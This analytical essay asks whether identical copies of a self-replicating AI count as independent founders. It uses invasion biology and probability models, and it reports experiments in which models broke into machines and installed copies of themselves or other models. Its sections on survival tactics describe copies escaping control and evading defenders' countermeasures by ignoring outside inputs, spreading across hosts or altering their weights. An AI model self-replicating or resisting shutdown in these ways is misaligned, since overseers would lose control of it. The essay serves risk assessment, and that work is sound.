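# Whether identical AI copies count as independent founders

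## Founders, propagules and self-replicating AI

Biologists who study invasive species estimate the chance that a newcomer takes hold in a region from the number of individuals that arrive there. The simplest formula counts each arrival as a separate chance. A similar question is how likely some copies of an AI system would be to last if it could copy itself from one computer to another and many copies escaped. A thousand copies may not give the system a thousand separate chances, because they all run the same model and whatever stops one may stop the rest.

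In biology, a *propagule* is an individual, or a group arriving together, that could found a population. *Propagule pressure* is the number of individuals that arrive and the number of separate releases they arrive in. *Establishment* is the formation of a population that sustains itself without further arrivals, and *persistence* is how long that population lasts afterwards.

From the 1870s to the 1920s, for example, growers shipped live oysters from the Atlantic coast of the United States to the Pacific coast, and many other Atlantic species travelled with them and settled there. *Sources of Variation Influencing the Probability of Invasion and Establishment*, part of a National Academies study of ships' ballast water, reports that the recorded invasions by that route ended when the trade did. Each shipment was a release, the animals carried along with the oysters were the propagules, and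 fifty years of shipments added up to heavy propagule pressure.

Most introductions fail. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* gives establishment rates of about 10% for invasive weeds and up to 30% for conservation programmes and biological pest control, where people choose the site carefully. Most failed populations die out within a few generations. Introducing more individuals improves the odds. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a meta-analysis covering plants, invertebrates and vertebrates, found a positive average effect of propagule pressure under every hypothesis it tested, and the number of individuals mattered most for establishment between 10 and 100.

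### The formula for independent founders

Let *p* be the chance that a single founder leaves a surviving lineage, that is, a line of descendants that does not die out. The chance that it leaves none is 1 − *p*. If two founders succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that both fail is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and for *N* founders the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Establishment needs only one success, so its probability *E* is whatever remains:

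E = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Founders (N) | Chance that all fail | Chance of establishment (E) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

While *N* × *p* is small, *E* is close to *N* × *p*, so ten founders are nearly ten times as likely to establish a population as one. The curve then flattens, because extra founders mostly arrive where establishment was already likely without them. With a thousand founders, establishment is almost certain even though each founder has a 99% chance of failing.

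The table depends on multiplying the founders' chances of failure, which is correct only if one founder's failure gives no information about the others' prospects. A hundred birds released on one island in the same week will all face the same winter. *Parsing propagule pressure*, a study of colonisation in novel environments, found that the number of separate introductions drove success, not the size of each, as one would expect if individuals that arrive together tend to succeed or fail together.

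Records of bird introductions allow a rough check on the formula. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, counted 67 releases of two birds each, of which 18 (27%) succeeded. If a pair counts as one founder, since a lone bird cannot breed, the formula predicts that releases of five pairs should succeed 79% of the time, but only 4 of the 17 releases of ten birds (24%) succeeded.

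Seventeen releases is a small sample, and people may have released different species, or chosen different places, when they had ten birds to spare. Numbers still matter despite the mismatch. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a re-analysis of the same 832 introductions, found a strong positive effect of founding population size, and the estimated effect roughly tripled once the analysts accounted for the kind of bird and the place of release. But some combinations of species and place are hopeless however many birds are released, and a formula that multiplies each bird's chance of failure leaves that out.

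### What an AI copy consists of

In the AI case, the founder is a copy, meaning a running instance of an AI system with the same weights as another. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a developer sets by training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To do anything, a model also needs a *harness*, the program around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a host machine powerful enough to run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines copying as the transfer of weights, harness and prompt (the written instructions that set the system its task).

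Only some of these parts are the same in every copy. The weights are identical by definition. Two copies may start with the same harness and instructions, but their memories diverge as soon as they work on different things, and their hosts may be in different countries and have different owners. Biological founders always differ at least a little, because organisms cannot reproduce without error. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for language models to reproduce and evolve, and points out that a model, unlike any organism, can lower its own mutation rate to zero.

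Counting the machines an AI program has captured can overstate the number of models running. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental program that spread through a test network and ran a language model on the more powerful machines it captured. Weaker machines, such as small connected devices, ran only the harness and sent their queries to a model elsewhere on the network.

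Defenders could try to remove such copies in two ways. A *host-level countermeasure* removes one copy, or the copies on one machine or account, as when an administrator wipes a server or a cloud company closes an account. If a thousand copies sit on a thousand separate machines, defenders have to do this a thousand times. A *model-level countermeasure* exploits a property that all copies share, so it works on every copy it reaches. For example, if defenders found an input that reliably made one copy stop working, they would have good reason to try it on the others, because they all have the same weights. Treating copies as separate founders seems reasonable when defenders are wiping servers, but much less so when they have an input like that.

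### What laboratories have shown

Until recently researchers could test only pieces of self-replication. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a broad set of such tests. It covers four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring the money or computing power to run them, and persistence, meaning keeping hold of those machines and staying out of human control for extended periods. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families.

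AISI scored the models generously, using a measure called pass@10, which credits a model with a task if at least one of ten tries succeeds. By the founder formula, ten independent tries with a 7% chance each will produce at least one success about half the time. Models did well at renting computing power and badly at passing identity checks, getting around realistic protections on weights and setting up deployments that would last. In the paper behind the benchmark, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI also cautioned that a model able to do every component task might still fail to replicate itself.

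In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, reported a test of the whole sequence. They told each model to break into a target machine with one deliberate weakness and install a complete working system there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%). If refusals count as failures, the rates are 7% and 27%.

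On the same test, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These rates measure how well a model can break into a machine and set up another model there, which is a large part of self-replication but not all of it. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of runs, so the rate has risen steeply.

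Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment.

Guan and colleagues let their program run for longer, in 15 separate seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common weaknesses. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run. The longest chains reached seven generations, and the mean was about five. Its language model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

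The newest study, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026), tested whether models could spread across even cheaper devices, such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could carry out many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. GLM-5.2, a far larger open-weight model, completed a simplified version of the task. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some security steps from this version.

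GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the model reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. No model small enough to run on the devices can yet reach other devices reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that such a population might double only every few days, but would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

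### Copying is not the same as lasting

Several security specialists think these results are of little use for predicting what would happen outside the test environments. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared those environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very hard to miss. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also cited the size of modern models and the suspicious traffic that moving them would cause.

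Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, the prompt named the machine to attack, and they suspect that the main bottleneck in practice would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable processors. They also note that no weights were copied when Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped its test environment in 2026. They are less convinced that defenders would detect the copying in time. Large transfers are routine on machines that do AI work, and a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to notice an intruder, by one industry estimate.

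In a wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had pointed in opposite directions. They considered only systems available up to mid-2025, so their rating doesn't cover the 2026 experiments. Those experiments seem to me to settle that some open-weight models can copy themselves between poorly defended machines. Whether the copies can persist is still an open question, because none of the experiments measured how long a population of copies lasts while people are hunting for it.

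The success rates above measure how often a copy produces another copy, whereas *p* in the formula is the chance that a copy's line of descendants survives. A copy that had one attempt with a 19% chance of success and then lost its host would leave 0.19 successors on average, and a lineage like that dies out quickly. If nobody disturbed the same copy for a month, it could try many times. So *p* depends on the defenders at least as much as on the model, and nobody has measured it.

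Suppose *p* is 1% and a thousand copies are running. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one lineage survives is 99.996%. If a single shared cause decides the fate of all of them, the chance is 1%, the same as for one copy. Do a thousand copies count as *N* = 1,000, *N* = 1, or something in between?

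## What it means for copies to be identical, distinct or independent

A thousand copies may count as fewer than a thousand founders, depending on whether their fates are independent. Copies with the same weights can still have independent fates, but running them on separate machines is not enough to ensure this. Independence is easy to misjudge because people use "the same" and "separate" to describe several different relations.

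A and B are *distinct* if they are two things, not one. They are *identical* if they are alike in every property that matters for the purpose at hand. Their fates are *independent* if news about one gives no information about the other. They are *coordinated* if they act on shared information, such as messages between them or a common plan.

Being alike links two people's chances of dying only when the cause of death acts through something they have in common. Identical twins are distinct people who start life with the same genes. If they live in different cities and one dies in a car crash, the other's chance of dying in a car crash doesn't change. But if one develops Huntington's disease, which is caused by a single faulty gene, the other will almost certainly develop it too. Being in the same place can also link people's fates, even if they are nothing alike. Strangers on a ship have different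 genes, ages and plans, but if the ship sinks in mid-ocean, one passenger's death is strong evidence that the others died too.

Coordination can make copies of an AI model more likely to fail together if they all choose the same place, or less likely if they agree to spread out. Copies might coordinate without messages, because each could predict what another would do in the same position by working out what it would do itself. A thousand copies that reason alike might then all choose the same cloud company as the safest place to hide, and all lose their machines when that company investigates. To spread out, they would need some difference between them, such as different random numbers or a list assigning each copy to a place.

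### Genets and ramets

Many plants copy themselves, so botanists have long had to decide what to count. They call everything that grew from one seed a *genet*, and each stem or shoot that could live by itself a *ramet*. Strawberry plants send out runners that take root, so a bed of fifty plants may hold fifty ramets and only one genet. *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, a study of how to estimate the age of such organisms, notes that ramets often become physiologically independent after a few years, when they separate from the parent. A biologist can therefore count two populations in one meadow, one of genets and, nested inside it, one of ramets.

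In a short 1977 paper, *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?*, the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued for counting genets. Many dandelions set seed without fertilisation, so each seed carries its mother's genes, and female aphids bear daughters without mating for much of the year. Janzen argued that natural selection acts on the whole clone as one individual. On this view, the dandelions scattered across a field are parts of one large organism, like a tree without a trunk. That may be the right count for studying evolution, but it doesn't measure how likely the clone is to die out. That risk depends a good deal on the plants being separate, because no single cut can kill them all.

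*Post-glacial biogeography of trembling aspen inferred from habitat models and genetic variance* describes Pando, in Utah, as the largest confirmed aspen clone, with 47,000 stems on 43 hectares and an estimated mass of 6,000 tonnes. The stems look like separate trees, but they all grow from one root system, which can send up new stems after a fire has killed the old ones. Felling one stem leaves the others standing, whereas a drought that killed the roots would kill them all.

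Bienau (2016), writing about Arctic plants, lists a lower risk of death for the genet (the whole clone) among the benefits of clonal growth, and the spread of pathogens between ramets (its individual stems) among the drawbacks. The shared cause of infection, meaning a single event or condition that decides many fates at once, is the root connection between the stems, not their similarity. Two unrelated trees whose roots had grown together could pass on the same infection.

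*Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* (Ally, Ritland and Otto, 2010) reports that male fertility in trembling aspen declines as a clone ages, even though the clone can keep producing new stems. A clone's decline can therefore affect even its youngest stems.

### Which part of an AI system is the individual

Some writers on AI safety have used Pando, a grove of aspen trunks that share one root system, to argue that the human idea of an individual fits AI badly. A person's body, memory and goals normally stay together, so we rarely need to specify which one we mean. In an AI system they can be separate, and "the AI" can mean one running copy, the weights that many copies share, or the *persona*, the character that the model plays when it answers.

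Aspens raise the same puzzle. A cutting from Pando, an aspen grove with a single root system, would have Pando's genes but not its roots if it were planted in another valley, much like a copy of a model's weights on a machine in another country. A branch from a different aspen grafted onto one of Pando's stems would share the roots but not the genes, like a different model plugged into the same harness, memory and server. Whether either of them "is" Pando has no single answer, but we can estimate persistence without one by identifying which events would kill the cutting and the old grove together.

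The choice of unit changes what counts as extinction. If the unit is the weights of an open-weight model, they will probably outlast any escaped population, because people all over the world have the file on their disks. But a stored file can't found a population until somebody runs it, so it is better to count running copies.

Personas complicate the count further because they can replicate without copying any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks by itself, stores each agent's instructions, personality and notes in a few text files, which total about 50 kilobytes. These files are what distinguish one agent from another. The model usually runs elsewhere, often on the servers of a company that charges for its use. To replicate, such an agent would have to copy its files to a new machine, install the freely available program there and find a way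 to pay for a model. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much space as the files. The objection that defenders would notice such a large transfer does not apply to a transfer of 50 kilobytes.

Two agents with the same text may run on different models. They belong to one lineage but are not strictly copies, because their weights differ, and an input that disables one model may not affect the other. Their shared text can still expose them to the same risk. If it includes a command to fetch new instructions from one website, whoever controls the website controls every agent with that text.

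Agents can also be distinct without being independent. A thousand agents with different personas may all rent the same company's model. The company could then stop them all by cutting off their access, provided it could tell their requests from those of ordinary customers. An agent that can switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on its own machine, could keep running.

### Conditional independence

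A language model normally chooses each word at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so two copies with the same instructions can act differently. One may find a way into a machine while the other gives up. If the copies sample separately and never interact, their outcomes are independent in one sense, but an estimate of their survival can still be wrong if it treats them as independent.

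Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, without knowing which it is, and tosses it twice. Neither toss affects the other. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. If it lands heads, the coin is probably the 90% coin, so the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 82%. The tosses are therefore correlated for anyone who doesn't know which coin was drawn, although they would be independent for someone who did.

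Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Let A and B be the survival of two copies' lineages, and let S be the state of whatever the copies have in common. The outcomes are conditionally independent given S if

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S)

where the upright bar means "given". To get the chance that both survive, one has to work out this product for each possible state of S and average the results, weighted by how likely each state is. Multiplying the two overall chances of survival gives a different and usually lower number.

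In the AI case, S might be whether defenders find an input that disables the model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, in which case no lineage survives. If they don't, each lineage has a 20% chance of surviving, independently of the other. Overall, each lineage therefore has a 10% chance of surviving. Treating the two as independent puts the chance that both survive at 1%, but the true figure is 2%. Learning that one lineage has survived raises the other's chance from 10% to 20%, because it shows that defenders did not find the input. Learning that one has failed lowers the other's chance to about 9%. The error is small with two copies but grows with the number of copies, as the next section shows.

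This correlation exists only in the estimate, because whoever estimates how long a population of copies would last has to do it without knowing whether the model has a fatal weakness. Whether it does or not, one copy's fate doesn't affect another's. Adding copies evens out the luck of individual copies but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the weakness. The arithmetic is the same if the shared event is still to come, such as a defender's lucky discovery next month.

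*Modeling Investments in Seeds, Clonal Offspring, and Translocation in a Clonal Plant* (Gardner and Mangel, 1999) uses the same structure in a model of a plant. In each time step, the whole genet has a 2% chance of dying. If it survives, each ramet has a 5% chance of dying. The death of a connected ramet can change that figure in the model, but it doesn't in the standard settings, so ramets die independently of each other if the genet survives. By these numbers, a ramet's total chance of dying in one step is 6.9%. If the ramet beside it has died, its chance is 33%, because the whole genet may have died.

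In this model a plant can insure against the death of the genet by making seeds. Gardner and Mangel use "seeds" loosely, for any offspring that leave the parent and may settle far away, including seeds that form without fertilisation and drifting fragments of the clone. Some of these are genetically identical to the parent but still escape the genet's death because they have left.

*Patterns of Ramet Survivorship in Clonal Fragments of the Stoloniferous Plant* (Eriksson, 1988) tested whether ramets are independent, using four years of records of silverweed in a seashore meadow. Silverweed spreads by runners, and its daughter plants can live by themselves within a year. The number of surviving daughters per mother fitted a model in which daughters died independently, and a daughter's survival did not depend significantly on the fate of its sisters on the same runner. However, survival was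 related to clone size in one of the years, and it varied with a daughter's position along the runner.

Separate rooting seems to have made the plants' deaths nearly independent, at least over four years. That is too short a period to rule out a disease or flood that kills whole clones once in fifty years, since the deaths would look independent in all the other years. Similarly, trials of self-replication on undefended networks don't measure how many copies the same countermeasure would stop.

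### The argument for counting copies as one founder

The case for *N* = 1 has four premises:

1. Copies have the same weights, and therefore the same dispositions: in the same situation they tend to act alike.
2. Copies with the same dispositions have the same weaknesses.
3. Copies fail mainly because defenders exploit such weaknesses.
4. A countermeasure that exploits a shared weakness reaches every copy before any copy has changed.

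If all four are true, a single event determines whether the whole population survives, so a thousand copies are about as likely to last as one.

The claim about dispositions requires only that copies share one disposition that holds across most instructions and memories and that defenders can use. Copies with the same weights can still behave differently, because instructions, memory, harness and chance also affect behaviour. In Air and colleagues' replication tests, for example, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in more than half of its runs and attempted it in the rest.

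Even copies with the same dispositions can differ in their weaknesses, because many weaknesses lie outside the model. One copy may run on a machine that its owner checks daily while another runs on a machine that everybody has forgotten, and only some harnesses may filter the messages that reach the model. An input that exploits a weakness in the model may also work only some of the time, but repeating it reduces this protection. If an input stops a copy in 60% of attempts, one attempt on each of a thousand copies leaves about 400 running. Ten independent attempts on each would probably leave none. Repeating the input will not stop copies whose filters block it every time.

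The claim that copies fail mainly through model-level countermeasures is the least well supported of the four, because nobody has watched a population of AI copies die out. Copies might instead fail mostly because an owner reinstalls a machine, a stolen payment card expires or the copy makes a mistake. The mix of causes probably depends on how many copies there are. Ten unnoticed copies would be at risk mostly from accidents. But ten thousand would be a public emergency, which would give defenders reason to look for a countermeasure that works on all of them.

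Defenders may not reach every copy in time, because they can use a disabling input only on copies that accept input from them. A copy that ignores messages from strangers, or connects to the internet for a few minutes a week, may never receive it. Copies could also change before defenders reach them, but making more copies quickly does not help, because each new copy has the same weakness. A copy escapes only if it alters its weights, guards its inputs or switches to another model. A model that copies itself without error, as Hintze noted it could, lacks the accidental changes that sometimes save a biological population.

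### The argument for counting every copy

The opposite argument, for something close to *N* = 1,000, has three premises:

1. Founders fail mainly through local accidents.
2. Copies on different hosts meet different accidents.
3. One surviving copy can rebuild the population.

If these assumptions are true, the population dies out only if each of its thousand copies has a separate accident before any of them can replace the losses.

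Invasion biology offers some support for the premise about rebuilding. *Why Reproductive Systems Matter for the Invasion Biology of Plants* (Barrett, 2011) explains Baker's law, the rule that plants able to fertilise themselves are more likely than others to found a colony from a single individual, because they need neither a mate nor a pollinator. An AI copy that can install another copy has the same advantage. Barrett also reports that water hyacinth has spread from South America to more than 50 countries, although a survey found that one clone dominated about three-quarters of the populations it sampled. Shared genes have not doomed that plant so far, but such a survey would miss clones that a single disease wiped out early, so the success of one clone is weak evidence about clones in general.

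The premise about local accidents invites the reverse of the objection to its counterpart in the argument for one founder, because copies could also fail through shared causes. Nobody is looking for most weeds that arrive in a new country, but people would probably hunt for escaped AI copies once they knew about them, and hunters share what they learn. The strength of each argument therefore depends on what proportion of copies would fail through shared causes and what proportion through local ones, which nobody has measured.

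Different hosts may also have more in common than their locations suggest. A program that breaks into machines through one flaw ends up only on machines with that flaw. Those machines may run the same software, and a security update or scanning tool may reach many of them in the same week. A thousand hosts chosen at random would face a wider variety of accidents than a thousand that were all broken into the same way.

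A population rebuilt from one surviving copy inherits that copy's vulnerabilities and any resistance it has. Suppose defenders remove 999 copies with a disabling input, and the last one survives because its machine was switched off that day. It can make a thousand more, but defenders can disable them all with the same input. If the last copy instead survived because its lineage had changed, the new population will be resistant and defenders will have to find another way to disable it. Rebuilding also takes free hosts and time, and both become scarcer once people are searching.

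### Four cases

Two copies with the same weights on one server are distinct, but an administrator who wipes the disk removes both. They count as one founder for any cause that acts on the machine, and replacing one of them with an entirely different model would not change that. The second copy protects only against failures inside the first, such as a program crash or a bad decision. Some populations that look widely spread also depend on a single machine. Where weaker machines rely on a model running elsewhere, as in Guan and colleagues' experiment, losing one server could disable several of them.

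Suppose a hospital in one country and a bank in another run the same open-weight model, each with its own instructions and hardware. The copies are independent with respect to host-level causes, so a power cut at the hospital gives no information about whether the bank's copy is still running. An input that makes the model stop working would probably affect both copies, unless one operator's filters blocked it. Both operators may also read the same security warning and switch the model off on the same day, in which case human coordination would stop both copies without any communication between them.

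A fine-tuned descendant is a model made by training an existing model a little further, which changes some or all of its weights. It belongs to the same lineage but is no longer a copy. How independent it is of its parent depends on which weaknesses the extra training altered, not simply on how many weights changed. Training a model to write better legal letters may leave its response to a disabling input unchanged, while a small amount of training aimed at that response might remove it. The parent and descendant would then be independent with respect to that countermeasure but still share other weaknesses. Similarly, a mutation in one aspen stem may protect it from one fungus but not from drought.

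Two models that different companies trained on similar data share no weights, so strictly speaking, neither is a copy of the other. But both learned from much of the same text, often by similar methods, and may have the same weaknesses. If one input misleads both, defenders can use it against both. How often one input misleads both is an empirical question, and later evidence on how closely models fail together bears on it. Two such models on one server would be more likely to be lost on the same day than two exact copies that run on separate continents and accept no messages.

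## How shared fate changes the chance that at least one founder establishes

In the earlier example, defenders had a 50% chance of finding an input that disables every copy. If they didn't find one, each lineage had a 20% chance of surviving, so its overall chance was 10%. The table compares the true chance that at least one lineage survives with the result of putting that 10% into the formula for independent founders.

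| Copies | Formula with p = 10% | True chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 50% |

Survival depends on whether the defenders' search succeeds, so adding copies cannot raise the chance above 50%. The formula is nearly right for two copies, but for a hundred it wrongly makes survival look certain.

### Averaging over a shared p

The true figures come from applying the formula separately to each possible value of *p*, here 0% and 20%, and then averaging the results. The same procedure works for any number of possible values. If all founders have the same *p* but nobody knows what it is, the chance of establishment is

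E = average of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

where each possible value of *p* counts in proportion to its probability. The tempting shortcut does the two steps in the wrong order, by averaging *p* first and applying the formula afterwards.

The shortcut never underestimates the chance of establishment, because each increase in *p* raises that chance by less than the one before. With a hundred founders, raising *p* from 0% to 1% lifts the chance from 0% to 63%, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 23 points. So if *p* is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the chance of establishment is 43%, compared with 63% if *p* is known to be 1%. The general rule is called Jensen's inequality. The two answers agree only if there is a single founder or no uncertainty about *p*.

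This rule is about the average *p*, which can be far from anyone's best guess. Someone might think that *p* is probably 0.001%, which would give a 1% chance that at least one of a thousand copies establishes. If the same person allows a 10% chance that *p* is really 5%, the chance that at least one establishes is about 11%, so the 1% estimate was too low. The average *p* is now about 0.5%, and putting that into the formula gives 99%, which is far too high.

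### A formula for a spread of possible values

Two possible values of *p* are a crude description of most uncertainty. A common alternative is the beta distribution, a family of curves that spread probability over all the values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. Its height at *p* is

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the beta function, is the area under the top part of the expression. Dividing by it makes the total probability 1. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β). If α and β are both large, the curve is a narrow hump around the mean. If both are well below 1, most of the probability lies close to 0 and close to 1.

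The beta distribution is popular partly because it makes the averaging easy. For a given *p*, the chance that all *N* founders fail is (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the curve by this factor changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1 and leaves everything else alone. The area under the new top part is therefore B(α, β + N), and the average chance that all founders fail is B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). Establishment is the alternative:

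E = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, presented equations of this kind for species whose prospects vary by location. They point out that this variation lowers the chance of establishment disproportionately in larger founding populations. They expect to see this pattern in most data sets on founding populations, and conclude that unfavourable environments are often the major cause of failure.

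The correlation ρ between two founders follows from the same two numbers. Score each founder 1 if its lineage survives and 0 if it dies out, and call the mean of *p* *m*. A single score has variance m(1 − m). Given *p*, the scores are independent, so all the covariance between them comes from the uncertainty about *p* and equals the variance of *p*. For a beta distribution that variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets out for repeated attempts by a language model. Dividing one by the other gives

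ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The values of *m* and ρ therefore determine α and β. With a mean of 1% and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, α + β is 9, so α is 0.09 and β is 8.91. Learning that one lineage survived would then raise another's chance from 1% to 10.9%.

The table applies the formula to a thousand copies with a mean *p* of 1%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that at least one lineage survives | Average number of survivors if any survive |
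| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.996% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 139 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

Weak correlation only slightly lowers the chance that at least one copy survives. At ρ = 0.01, learning that one lineage survived would double another's chance, from 1% to 2%, but a thousand copies would still have a 91% chance of leaving at least one survivor. Most of the drop occurs as ρ rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so an estimate for AI copies depends heavily on where in that range their correlation lies. Even a rough measurement of the correlation would narrow the estimate considerably.

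A correlation of 0.1 lowers the chance of establishment so much because it makes extreme values of *p* likely. In the example, *p* has a 68% chance of being below 0.1%, where even a thousand copies will probably all fail, and about a 3% chance of being above 10%, where fifty copies would have been enough. Extra copies make much difference only when *p* is between those extremes.

The founders can also be taken one at a time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of AI models that write code, expresses the chance that all attempts fail as a product:

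β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × (β + 2)/(α + β + 2) × …

with one term for each founder. Each term is the chance that the next founder fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. In the example, the first copy has a 1% chance of success. After a hundred failures the next copy's chance is only 0.08%, because the failures are evidence that *p* is low. If the copies were independent, the hundred-and-first would still have a 1% chance.

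Successes raise the estimate. After *u* successes in *n* attempts, the distribution for *p* is still a beta distribution, now with parameters α + u and β + n − u. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses this rule to predict how often a language model will solve a mathematics problem from its results on a few short attempts. Defenders could apply the rule to copies if they could observe what happened to the first few.

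### Fewer successes, but larger ones

The last column of the table follows from the fact that correlation does not change the average number of surviving lineages. A thousand copies with a 1% chance each leave ten on average, because averages add up regardless of dependence. If correlation makes it less likely that any lineage survives, more must survive on average in the cases where some do. At ρ = 0.1, there is a 35% chance that at least one survives, and an average of 29 survive when any do, so the overall average is about ten. At ρ = 1, there is a 1% chance that all thousand survive, which also averages ten.

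Whether this trade helps the copies depends on how much extra survivors add. If one survivor can rebuild the whole population, extra survivors add little, and correlation hurts the copies. If the harm a population does is roughly proportional to its size, correlation does not change the average harm but concentrates it in fewer, worse cases. For someone planning for the worst case, the chance of establishment then understates the risk from correlated copies.

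### When a shared cause sets a ceiling

The example with the disabling input belongs to a simpler family. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause kills every copy, and let *q* be each copy's chance of leaving a surviving lineage if the shared cause does not occur. Then

E = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

In this all-or-nothing model, the part in square brackets approaches 1 as copies are added, so *E* approaches 1 − *c* but can't exceed it. With *c* at 50% and *q* at 20%, *E* is about 45% with ten copies and about 50% with a million.

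The beta model has no such ceiling. For large *N*, the chance that all founders fail is roughly a constant times N^(−α), which falls towards zero as *N* grows. In the example it is about 1.21 × N^(−0.09), which declines so slowly that halving the chance of total failure would take about 2,200 times as many copies.

The two models can give very different results even with the same mean and correlation. In the all-or-nothing model, ρ equals cq/(1 − m), where *m* is the mean chance of survival, (1 − c)q. For a mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, *q* must be 10.9% and *c* about 91%, so the chance that at least one founder establishes cannot exceed 9.2%, however many founders there are.

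| Copies | Independent | Beta model, ρ = 0.1 | All-or-nothing model, ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 21% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 35% | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 47% | 9.2% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 65% | 9.2% |

The two correlated models give similar chances that at least one of ten copies establishes, but with a million copies, one model gives a chance seven times as high as the other. Measuring the average survival rate and the correlation is already difficult, and even those two measurements would not be enough to estimate this chance for a large number of copies.

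The two models differ in whether *p* can be exactly zero. Enough founders will make establishment almost certain if *p* is even slightly above zero, but no number of founders helps if *p* is zero, so the ceiling is the chance that *p* is not zero. In the all-or-nothing model, *p* is zero with probability *c*. Under the beta distribution, *p* may be tiny but is always positive.

Real populations are finite, so a tiny *p* may have almost the same effect as zero. Suppose each lineage has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving if defenders find the disabling input, perhaps because its machine happens to be offline at the right time. As before, defenders have a 50% chance of finding the input, and each lineage has a 20% chance of surviving if they don't. A hundred copies have a 50% chance of leaving a survivor, a thousand have a 50.05% chance, and a million have an 82% chance. The chance can therefore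 rise above 50%, but only a very large population would raise it much.

That calculation assumes that each copy escapes independently. If one software setting protects either all of the copies or none of them, the setting is a shared cause and extra copies don't help. Whether a countermeasure creates a ceiling depends on whether any copy could survive it independently of the others.

### Two effective numbers of founders

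The effective number of founders is the number of independent founders that would give the same result as the correlated ones. This number depends on the result being compared, so it is difficult to replace all this with one figure.

Survey statisticians have long used a formula that goes by the name of Leslie Kish:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size measures how precisely an average can be estimated from correlated individuals. If a pollster interviews ten people in one household, their answers tend to agree, so they provide less information than answers from ten separate households. For founders, the average is the proportion that survive. If each of N founders survives with probability m, the variance of that proportion is m(1 − m)/N when their fates are independent. A positive correlation ρ between each pair multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which is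 the same as having fewer independent founders.

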